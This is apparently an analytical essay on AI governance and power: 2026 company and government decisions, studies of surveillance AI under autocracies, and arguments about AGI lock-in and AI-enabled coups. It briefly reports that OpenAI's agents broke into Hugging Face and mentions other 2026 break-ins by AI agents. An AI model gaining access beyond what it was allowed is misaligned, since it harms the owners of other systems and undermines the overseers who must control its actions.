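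Kapoor and Narayanan mainly worry about escalation. If publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability scarce has to do more than license a few companies. It must also restrict open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary paid access, the publication of research and the movement of researchers between countries. The next powerful technology would create the same demand for restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reasonably ask anyone who proposes such measures to say in advance where the restrictions would end.

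The history they cite is mixed. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software, proposed a back door for the authorities in all encryption, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and later executive decisions rolled these measures back, and encryption now protects online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a criminal. But terrorism with dynamite also helped expand surveillance by the FBI, which still operates today. Hurried rules seem to do lasting damage mainly when courts and legislatures are too weak or too frightened to revise them.

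In *Locked Down*, Leicht shares this worry but draws a different lesson. He fears that treating AI as a security matter could put the best systems in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", who would then be hard to dislodge. But he also thinks some of the security risks are real, so he would divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. This proposal is more useful than a general warning against urgency, because a government in a hurry can still divide power.

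Waiting for proof has its own dangers. Hendrix asked Nemitz when demanding evidence amounts to letting the catastrophe happen first. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report security flaws and help schools and hospitals test their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders used them too, and software became safer than it had been when teenagers managed to bring down major websites.

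Resilience is difficult to achieve because it requires a legislature to approve funding and many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and think this is why orders from the president look so attractive. They conclude that policymakers will either invest heavily in resilience or later have to take harsher, less effective measures. Although the two are among the best-known critics of urgency, their conclusion is an argument for acting soon.

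### How small decisions can add up

Those who disagree with the sceptics can accept that nobody makes a single choice and still fear the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe how people could lose influence gradually, without any decisive moment.

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 officials who can judge cases without AI, and needs at least 30 of them to train newcomers. Each year it uses AI to replace a tenth of those who remain. After 11 years it has 31 left (100 × 0.9¹¹), and after 12 years, 28. A minister could have changed course in any of the first 11 years by hiring and training a few people, but no single year's decision looked important. After the twelfth year, the agency can't restore the old system by itself. This is path dependence, because the agency could still borrow trainers from a neighbouring country. If every country had done the same, it would be closer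 to lock-in.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that governments might not react in time because they attend to visible crises. Each crisis takes money and skilled analysts away from prevention, until nobody is left who could recognise a slower danger. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they have formal ways to contest AI decisions and rules that direct attention to the most important problems.

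Those figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose and do not measure any real government. But the mechanism is familiar, since governments often neglect flood defences until there is a flood. Sahoo's remedies include constitutional limits on how much governments may delegate to AI, and constitutionally protected prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change. Such changes are much harder to pass than ordinary laws, but even in the simulation a country would have years to make them. The reply therefore does not prove that there is a single choice to make, though it does show that a policy of corrections needs people who can still make them.

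Some decisions also matter far more than others. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Californian AI policy report's claim that early design choices and security protocols will shape governance for a long time. A city can replace a bad parking chatbot the next year, but if a country puts its tax, health and voting records on one identity system, every agency will build its own software around it, and replacing it will become more expensive each year. Perhaps twenty such decisions matter a great deal and ten thousand hardly matter. Sceptics can accept this, but they then need to identify which decisions are the important ones.

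### What companies and governments decided in 2026

The events of 2026 give some idea of who can make the heavier decisions and whether anyone else has to follow.

| Decision | Who made it | Legally binding? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy on pausing (February) | The company | No | Rewrite the policy |
| Calls to pace AI development (July, September) | The writers of a letter, and Amodei | No | Ignore them |
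| EU enforcement powers (August) | EU legislators; the European Commission uses them | Yes | Amend the law |
| White House accord (September) | President Trump and six companies | No | Stop complying |
| US–China dialogue (September) | Trump and Xi | No | Cancel a meeting |
| New state laws | State legislatures and governors | Yes, under state law | Repeal, a court ruling or a federal law |

A company can stop its own work. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the August 2026 Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

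In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the view that nobody can choose for everyone, because a company gains little safety by stopping alone while its rivals carry on.

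Amodei responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry agree on a pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised to do the same. Neither the essay nor the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* required anyone to slow down.

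Competition law is a further obstacle because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A government that wanted companies to slow down together might first have to make that legal.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is one page long. According to the law firm, the companies promised internal controls to keep their models from gaining unintended access to other systems, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee everything. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later, when models were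 far more powerful, the commitments were still voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

On 3 December officials and the companies added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by then. The dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one. But the companies still set their own standards, and the accord includes no penalty for missing them.

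The United States and China announced their agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and wrote "in November". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Both governments promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the dialogue and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

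Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged to cooperate more on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange promised for November or whether officials also held a separate one.

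On the same day, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. So he was willing to talk to one rival about accidents while rejecting global rules.

Even the incident channel would first require domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to require their big companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to share. The four promises in the White House accord don't include a duty to report incidents to the government. Some American states now require such reports by law, so a treaty-like arrangement between two presidents may end up relying on state laws.

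Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors. A company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Illinois, so one state's rules can affect customers elsewhere. But a federal law could override the state laws, and Nemitz says that the Trump administration wants to bar states from making them. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles.

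Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Just before that, EU legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Legislators can weaken binding law too, but they have to do it in public and by a vote.

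### How far they were able to coordinate

Alarm in the summer of 2026 led to an accord and a dialogue between rival powers within a few months, which is fast for either, but everything that leaders agreed to so quickly was voluntary. The binding rules came from legislatures, and none covers the whole world or even the whole of the United States.

Decisions were less dispersed than the sceptics suggest, though they are right that nobody chose for everyone. The heads of six companies can meet in one room at the White House, and two presidents can open a channel between the countries that lead in AI. Having so few people involved makes an agreement easier to reach, and it also makes Leicht's fear of concentrated power more understandable.

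It also depends too much on individuals. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

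Narayanan and Kapoor see governments' ability to revise these arrangements as an advantage, since early rules are often wrong. People who fear an AI race see it as a weakness, because a company will hesitate to hold back a model if its rival can abandon the agreement next week.

The accord has not yet faced a hard test. Hiring an auditor by the end of December costs a large company very little. It would cost much more to withhold a profitable model because the auditor objected, while a competitor released a similar one. The channel with China would face a comparable test if one government had to admit that one of its companies had lost control of an AI system before the other government noticed.

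## Whether AI makes authoritarian rule last longer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to correct bad uses of AI as they go along, which is hard under a ruler nobody can vote out or take to court. Altman and Amodei think AI will help such rulers keep power. Researchers can already check parts of this claim, because police forces have been buying AI surveillance since the early 2010s. They have fairly good evidence that the surveillance reduces protest, but much weaker evidence that it keeps regimes in power.

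### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), covers China. It compares news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local authorities bought. Of almost 3 million government contracts, it identifies 28,023 in which public security agencies, such as the police, hired companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

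The agencies bought more after unrest. When a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) had about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter, its agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. They had bought only slightly more beforehand, so they seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

It was harder to find out whether the software worked. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police can't control. Thunder or heavy rain affects whether people turn out on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, so the researchers measured how strongly the same weather affected protest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

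One standard deviation more police AI, roughly the typical difference between prefectures, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protest by a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half, though cameras alone made no difference. AI in schools, hospitals and banks did not reduce protest, which makes it less likely that the result arose only because prefectures with more police AI were richer or better run.

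The design is clever, but the result is less precise than "a quarter" suggests. Only two of the four versions of the main calculation are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The incidents were also very unevenly spread, averaging 2.4 per prefecture per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few cities with many incidents may have had a large influence. Although the weather was outside officials' control, they chose how much AI to buy, so unmeasured differences between prefectures could still explain part of the effect.

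In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, an AI company produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of these were for shops and other commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think the police data and the money both helped, and they describe a loop in which the regime pays for better AI, which strengthens the regime.

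Economists have long expected autocracies to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. The loop would remove one reason to expect autocracies to weaken over time. But the number of new software programs is a rough measure of innovation, and Beraja and colleagues accept that fear of expropriation could still outweigh the benefit. They also say that AI is not the main reason for China's stability, at least so far. They measured local protests, but a regime can survive many protests or fall without any.

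### What happens in countries that import it

If AI keeps autocrats in power, it should also do so in countries that import it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them, about 15 per cent, and the United States made 215. A ban on Chinese exports would therefore not affect most of the trade.

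Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American companies showed no such tendency. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year of unusually high unrest.

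Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in turbulent years later held less free and fair elections. Beraja and colleagues think a shared cause is more likely than the AI having damaged the elections. A president who has decided to hold on to power, for example, may both order cameras and ban an opposition party. This explanation fits their findings that imports of Chinese arms also rose in times of unrest, and that elections also got worse, though less clearly, in countries that bought American surveillance AI.

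The study's most direct evidence about how long regimes last is a comparison of 44 countries. Of the 21 that bought more Chinese AI than average during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy. Of the 23 that bought less, five did. The difference depends on only six transitions. If these had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The result is little more than a reason for further research, which the study partly acknowledges by noting its small sample.

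### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) examined whether digital repression helps dictatorships survive. They scored dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 on six practices, including social media censorship, social media monitoring and internet shutdowns. When a regime's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, against an average of 58 per cent, so most of the protests still happened.

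Cambodia is their main example. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against protesters, so the case doesn't show how much the digital measures achieved on their own.

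Frantz and colleagues found that regimes that increased digital repression went on to use more torture and political killing, probably because they knew better whom to target. In Egypt, the government installed spying software on critics' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 people. AI could therefore make life under a dictatorship much worse without making the dictatorship last longer.

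Whether digital repression is linked to longer survival depends on the comparison. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another, one more point of digital repression was associated with an annual risk of collapse 1.3 percentage points lower. That is about a third of the average annual risk, which was 3.7 per cent. A regime with a constant annual risk of 3.7 per cent lasts 27 years on average (1 / 0.037), and one with a risk of 2.4 per cent lasts 42 years. The chance of surviving the next 20 years is 47 per cent (0.963²⁰) at the higher risk and 62 per cent (0.976²⁰) at the lower.

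But the result was not statistically significant when they used two other common methods, and it almost vanished when they followed each regime over time. China might be safer than Mozambique and also censor more, but there was no sign that a regime became safer when it began to censor more. This suggests that something else, such as a loyal army or a capable civil service, makes some regimes both durable and good at repression. The effect may also be real but hard to detect, since only 41 regimes collapsed in those 17 years.

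Some of the regimes that were most repressive online have fallen. Tunisia under Ben Ali had the third-highest average score among the dictatorships in the study, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters drove him out in 2011. Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were also near the top, and their rulers lost power after the study ended, Sudan's in 2019 and the other two in 2024. Censorship and spying may have delayed the fall of these regimes but did not prevent it.

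Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also calculated that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted almost 25 since then. Democracy Digest repeats the figure as a sign that digital tools have made autocracies more durable. It is weak evidence for that, because the average would probably have risen without those tools. Many new and fragile regimes appeared and collapsed in the decades after 1946, and the ones that survived to 2000 were more durable and have kept aging since. The data include the Saudi monarchy, dated from 1927, and Oman's, dated from 1741.

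How rulers lose power also matters. Coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9 per cent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, while the share ended by protests rose from 16 to 23 per cent. Surveillance of crowds therefore helps regimes counter a growing threat. It does less for an individual ruler, because insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, as Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*. A general who replaces the president may leave the regime unchanged. Rulers can also use the same technology against their own colleagues, and Yoo and Moon study one such use, online disinformation against rivals in the elite.

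A regime that owns the technology may not use it well, or at all. Daminov, a researcher at Central European University, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and noted that some technologically advanced ones seldom use covert repression, while some backward ones use it heavily. The opposition has technology too. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a contest in which a government decides how much to spend on prevention by guessing what its opponents will do, and they plan around what they expect from the government. If both sides get better tools, the government's technology alone does not show which side has gained an advantage.

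All this cross-country work is also limited because the six practices are mostly ways of controlling the internet, and the data stop in 2017, before governments had anything like today's AI. The results show that an earlier generation of digital tools did not clearly make regimes last longer, but tools that can read every message in a country might be more effective.

### False alarms and missed threats

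*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI systems for predicting dissent won't work as well as rulers hope. These systems give each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also harass many harmless people, who may turn against the regime. If it is high, the police leave most people alone but miss real opponents. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that more data and better engineering will not remove it.

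The problem arises because organisers are rare. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has 100 who are organising against the government. The table uses invented figures to show the results for one system at two settings and for a much better system.

| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting: catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
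| Strict setting: catches 60%, 0.1% false alarms | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 |
| Better system: catches 99%, 0.01% false alarms | 99 | 1 | about 100 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the police wrongly flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 people who are not organisers, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. At the strict setting, about one in 18 of those flagged is, but the police miss 40 organisers, which may be enough to start a movement.

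The last row shows that a better system can reduce both kinds of error at once, which weakens the claim that the dilemma is structural. Some errors always remain, and somebody must choose between them, but the dilemma is minor for a ruler who misses only one organiser and bothers only a hundred other people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give reasons to doubt that he could ever get such a system. People adapt by wearing masks, using code words and moving from public posts to private chats. Officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. The system would also have few examples to learn from. A spam filter can learn from billions of spam messages, but this city has at most 100 organisers, and the ones the police have already caught are probably the careless ones. These are good reasons to think that predicting dissent will improve more slowly than most uses of AI, but they do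 not establish a minimum error rate.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the police do next. Arresting everyone the loose setting flags would give 9,999 families a grievance, but hardly anyone would notice if the police quietly looked into each person first. If this second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 organisers and about 100 others. If it relied on the same gossip and camera footage, it would repeat many of the first check's mistakes. An officer who can check two people a day can check 500 in a working year, so checking all 10,089 people in a year would take about 20 officers, a small force for a city of a million.

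False alarms do some regimes little harm. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have detained very large numbers of people who had done nothing to threaten the state, and mass arrests of a small minority lost them little support elsewhere in China. False alarms can even help a ruler by spreading fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian call part of the power of surveillance a "panopticon bluff", after a design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Many people who believe they are always watched will behave as though they are. The dilemma is therefore most serious for a ruler who needs the goodwill of the people he is watching, for instance because they run his factories.

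Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China as evidence that rulers do face this problem. They describe "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control around sensitive moments, then loosen it abruptly and use propaganda to repair the damage. Their clearest case is the end of the zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for nearly three years, until nationwide protests broke out in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules.

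The case shows that even a government with enormous surveillance powers can misjudge how much people will put up with. It is less convincing as evidence about AI, because the lockdowns were a public health policy, the economy was also suffering, and people could be angry about being shut in their homes even if officials read the risk scores correctly. The Communist Party also survived. A government that can reverse a hated policy within weeks may last longer than one that can't, so the cycles could be a sign of strength as well as of error.

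China's rules for algorithms are more relevant. Since March 2022, big platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion have had to register details of those systems with the internet regulator and report changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian infer that the state constantly debates internally how many errors to accept. The register shows that the government cares about the settings as well as the results, but not which settings the police use to identify dissidents.

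### What rulers cannot find out

Dictators often know little about their own countries, because people who fear punishment hide what they think and officials who fear dismissal report that all is well. A ruler can therefore believe he is popular until shortly before he falls. If AI solved this problem, it could keep regimes in power even without arrests, because rulers would learn about grievances in time to deal with them.

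AI can help authoritarian rulers learn what angers people. Frantz and colleagues describe how the Chinese authorities often leave complaints about local corruption online to see which officials anger people. AI could go through millions of such complaints and detect, for example, growing anger about unpaid wages in one province. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, cites Xu Xu's 2020 finding that digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression and lets a ruler spend less on buying support.

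But people soon learn what the authorities are reading. Suppose a third of a town's workers are furious about their wages, and the police question everyone who says so online. Next month only the reckless still complain, and a system that estimates anger from posts will show that the town has calmed down. The more the state punishes what it finds, the less it can learn from its data. It can instead track where people go and whom they meet, which are harder to fake, but a visit to a friend may have nothing to do with politics.

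Local officials can also distort the data. If Beijing judges a mayor by the number of protests in his city, he has a reason to record a protest as a traffic problem, and a system trained on his records will learn to overlook protests. Cameras that send footage straight to the capital would make this harder. AI could in this way strengthen the central government against its own local officials, which may matter as much to a ruler as the ability to watch the public.

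Surveillance also needs many people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's system depends above all on the party's local organisation, the police and a huge network of informants, and that technology supplements them. This would explain why other countries that buy Chinese cameras do not get the same results. A camera can record a man entering a flat, but the police usually need someone like a neighbour to tell them that he went there to plan a strike.

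The opposite view starts from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020) notes that in 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 employees and, by various accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a population of 16 million. Even the lower figure means one informant for every 32 people. Few dictatorships could organise surveillance on that scale with people, but software can read text messages in place of paid staff.

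*AI-tocracy* reports that a year after a Chinese police department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring noticeably fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was therefore saving labour, but the police still needed people to interpret what it found. Pei's argument is probably right about the cameras of the 2010s, but it will be weaker if language models can also do the desk officers' work, by reading an informant's report, comparing it with bank records and suggesting whom to question. People would still have to supply the report and knock on the door, unless machines took over that work too.

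### AI as a danger to the regime itself

A few writers think AI will make authoritarian rulers less secure. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that no state, democratic or not, can hold to account. One of his examples is software agents that run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Such an agent can hold money and act without a company behind it, so the police have no office to raid and no director to arrest. Veitch compares authoritarian states to countries that cannot keep out polluted air or a global market crash.

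The comparison goes too far. A dictatorship can cut off a data centre's electricity, block foreign websites and imprison the people who maintain a system, all without a court's permission. Veitch does not describe a case in which an authoritarian government lost control to an AI system. He argues more persuasively that governments adopt AI in their tax offices, armies and police for efficiency and then find it hard to manage without it, which applies equally to autocracies.

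The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* similarly predicts that digital technology in general will become a critical weakness for authoritarian regimes. A secret police made up of thousands of local offices is inefficient, but it is hard to disable all at once. If one system identifies suspects, controls payments and directs patrols, a foreign hacker or an angry engineer could quickly disable all three functions across the country. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make it easier to imagine such an attack happening without anyone ordering it.

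The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the system. The head of surveillance can read the president's messages and is in the best position to hide a plot. Dictators have long had this problem with their secret police chiefs, and have usually set up rival agencies to watch one another. They could do the same with AI, though they would lose some of the savings. AI probably makes a regime safer from mass protest but more exposed to a few insiders, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

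### Why the decline of democracy proves little

Democracy has declined while AI has spread. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of several thousand experts. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, it counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies had not outnumbered democracies for more than twenty years. Freedom House, an American organisation, reported in *Freedom in the World 2025* that freedom had declined worldwide for the nineteenth year in a row.

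That run of losses began in 2006, years before a police force could buy reliable facial recognition, so AI cannot have started it. AI may have made it worse since, but much else happened in the same years, including a financial crisis and China's growing wealth. In several countries, elected leaders weakened the courts and the press with ordinary laws and loyal appointments. Causation can also run the other way, since the export study found that governments buy surveillance AI when they are already in trouble.

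The number of autocracies also doesn't measure how long each one lasts. The world could have 90 of them because three new ones appear every year and each lasts 30 years, or because four or five appear every year and each lasts 20. To find out whether AI makes autocracies last longer, researchers have to follow individual regimes from beginning to end.

### What evidence would settle it

Autocracies seldom collapse, so following them to see whether AI prolongs their rule will take a long time. Suppose half of today's roughly 90 autocracies used AI heavily and this cut their annual risk of collapse from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent, the difference that Frantz and colleagues found between regimes. Researchers would need about 2,700 regime-years of data from each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 45 regimes in each half, that would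 take about 60 years. If AI cut the risk to 1 per cent, it would take only about 11 years. Finding no effect by the late 2030s would be good evidence against the most alarming claims but only weak evidence against modest ones.

Other evidence could come sooner. Researchers could extend the Chinese data beyond 2020 to see whether police AI still dampens protest after people have had years to adapt. If it does not, Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about adaptation. Researchers could also check whether protests increase where a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy shuts down a surveillance system for a month. If they regularly do, the system must have been holding them back. Stricter export controls might provide a similar test if they deprived some autocracies of AI for reasons unrelated to their stability.

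Police files would be the most useful evidence, but they are the hardest to get. They would show how many people a system flagged, how many of those the police investigated and how many turned out to be organising anything. When the Stasi fell, citizens occupied its offices and saved most of its archive. Historians of today's surveillance may also have to wait for a regime to fall, in which case their files would come only from regimes that AI had failed to keep in power.

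## Whether a regime could become permanent

Given the difference in risk that Frantz and colleagues found between regimes, a dictatorship would last 42 years on average instead of 27, which is more than half a lifetime but not permanent. The argument that a regime could last forever depends on AI that can take over the work of governing, and nobody has built such AI yet.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the argument most fully in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very capable AI. They claim that AGI would let people record almost any goal in great detail and build an institution that faithfully pursued it. They argue that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if the holders of most of the world's wealth and armed force created it together and gave it the means to defend itself.

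By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular person. Their argument does not require AI to be cleverer than people. Their claim is easier to defend than a forecast because it is only about what people could do with enough time and money. They do not claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI existed, or that anyone will build one, and perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they could not later change.

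### What has ended regimes in the past

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have not lasted. The first is that other countries can help bring a government down, a threat that a world government would not face. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Other countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

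A regime can also change when its ruler dies. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because old age seldom removes a dictator, but the successor may change a great deal when it does. Old age may also be starting to matter more. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average dictator was 55 in 1950 and is 65 now, while the average democratic leader is still about 55. AI systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from assassins.

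New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end if people ran out of important things to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think it could stop mattering much earlier, because no invention would help a powerless group overthrow a coalition that already had overwhelming force and as many loyal machines as it wanted.

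Rebellion is the last reason regimes end. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, which could not happen if the soldiers and police were loyal machines. Others succeed even though the regime's forces stay loyal, but these would fail against a strong enough regime.

### How an institution could keep its goals

A written constitution preserves its writers' words but not everything they meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store an AI that had questioned the founders at length, before they died, about how to apply their principles in difficult cases. Whenever a new dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of that AI and ask it to judge.

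Keeping the copies intact is the easier part. Suppose several computers each hold one, and every year the institution compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. If each computer has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting its copy in a year, most of the copies will be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years with three computers, and about once in 2.3 billion years with eleven. The calculation fails if one event can damage many copies. Spreading the computers around the world keeps a single earthquake from damaging most of them, but a hacker might reach them all. Finnveden and colleagues name cyber security as their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need.

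The institution also needs its AI to do what the founders intended, which researchers call alignment. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than companies do today. AI of about human ability would be enough. The institution could forbid rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years testing them. The founders might also accept an AI that shared most of their values, since their grandchildren might share fewer. If alignment proves impossible, then according to the paper, AI systems that nobody controls would probably end up in charge, and normal politics would not return.

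Natural disasters would be a small threat. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that one would destroy humanity or cause civilisation to collapse beyond recovery. At that rate, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. An institution run by machines should do better, because it could store enough energy to survive years without sunlight and would not depend on harvests.

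The cost of watching the population is a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Having one AI watch one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so after ten years the cost per person would be between $15,000 a year, which most of the world still couldn't afford, and $300, which is affordable. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AGI would make the world much richer, and that such close watching is probably unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to settle in space.

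### Rule without soldiers and officials

Replacing human soldiers and officials with AI is the part of the argument with the most immediate political importance, because a regime could benefit from it within a year. When protests drove out Ben Ali in Tunisia, officers and civilians who had supported him helped to move the country towards democracy. If a ruler's army and ministries consisted of AI systems that obeyed him, they would contain no people who could change sides in this way.

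Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this problem in a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups. They argue that anyone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI could do the work instead. This applies to democracies too. An elected president who wants to ignore an election result needs police to arrest his opponents and officials to carry out his decrees. If AI systems do these jobs and obey whoever commands them, he may need only the few people who control the systems, and he could ignore the result without first changing the constitution.

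A democracy could guard against this by building military and police AI systems that obey the law and refuse a president's illegal orders. A machine that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. It is hard to decide who should write and check the machines' instructions, because one dishonest engineer might be able to change whom a whole army obeys.

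A successful coup would still fall far short of permanent rule. The usurper could quarrel with his allies or lose a war, and he would eventually need a successor. He would also depend on people until AI had replaced them all, so the engineers and officers carrying out that replacement would have a last chance to refuse.

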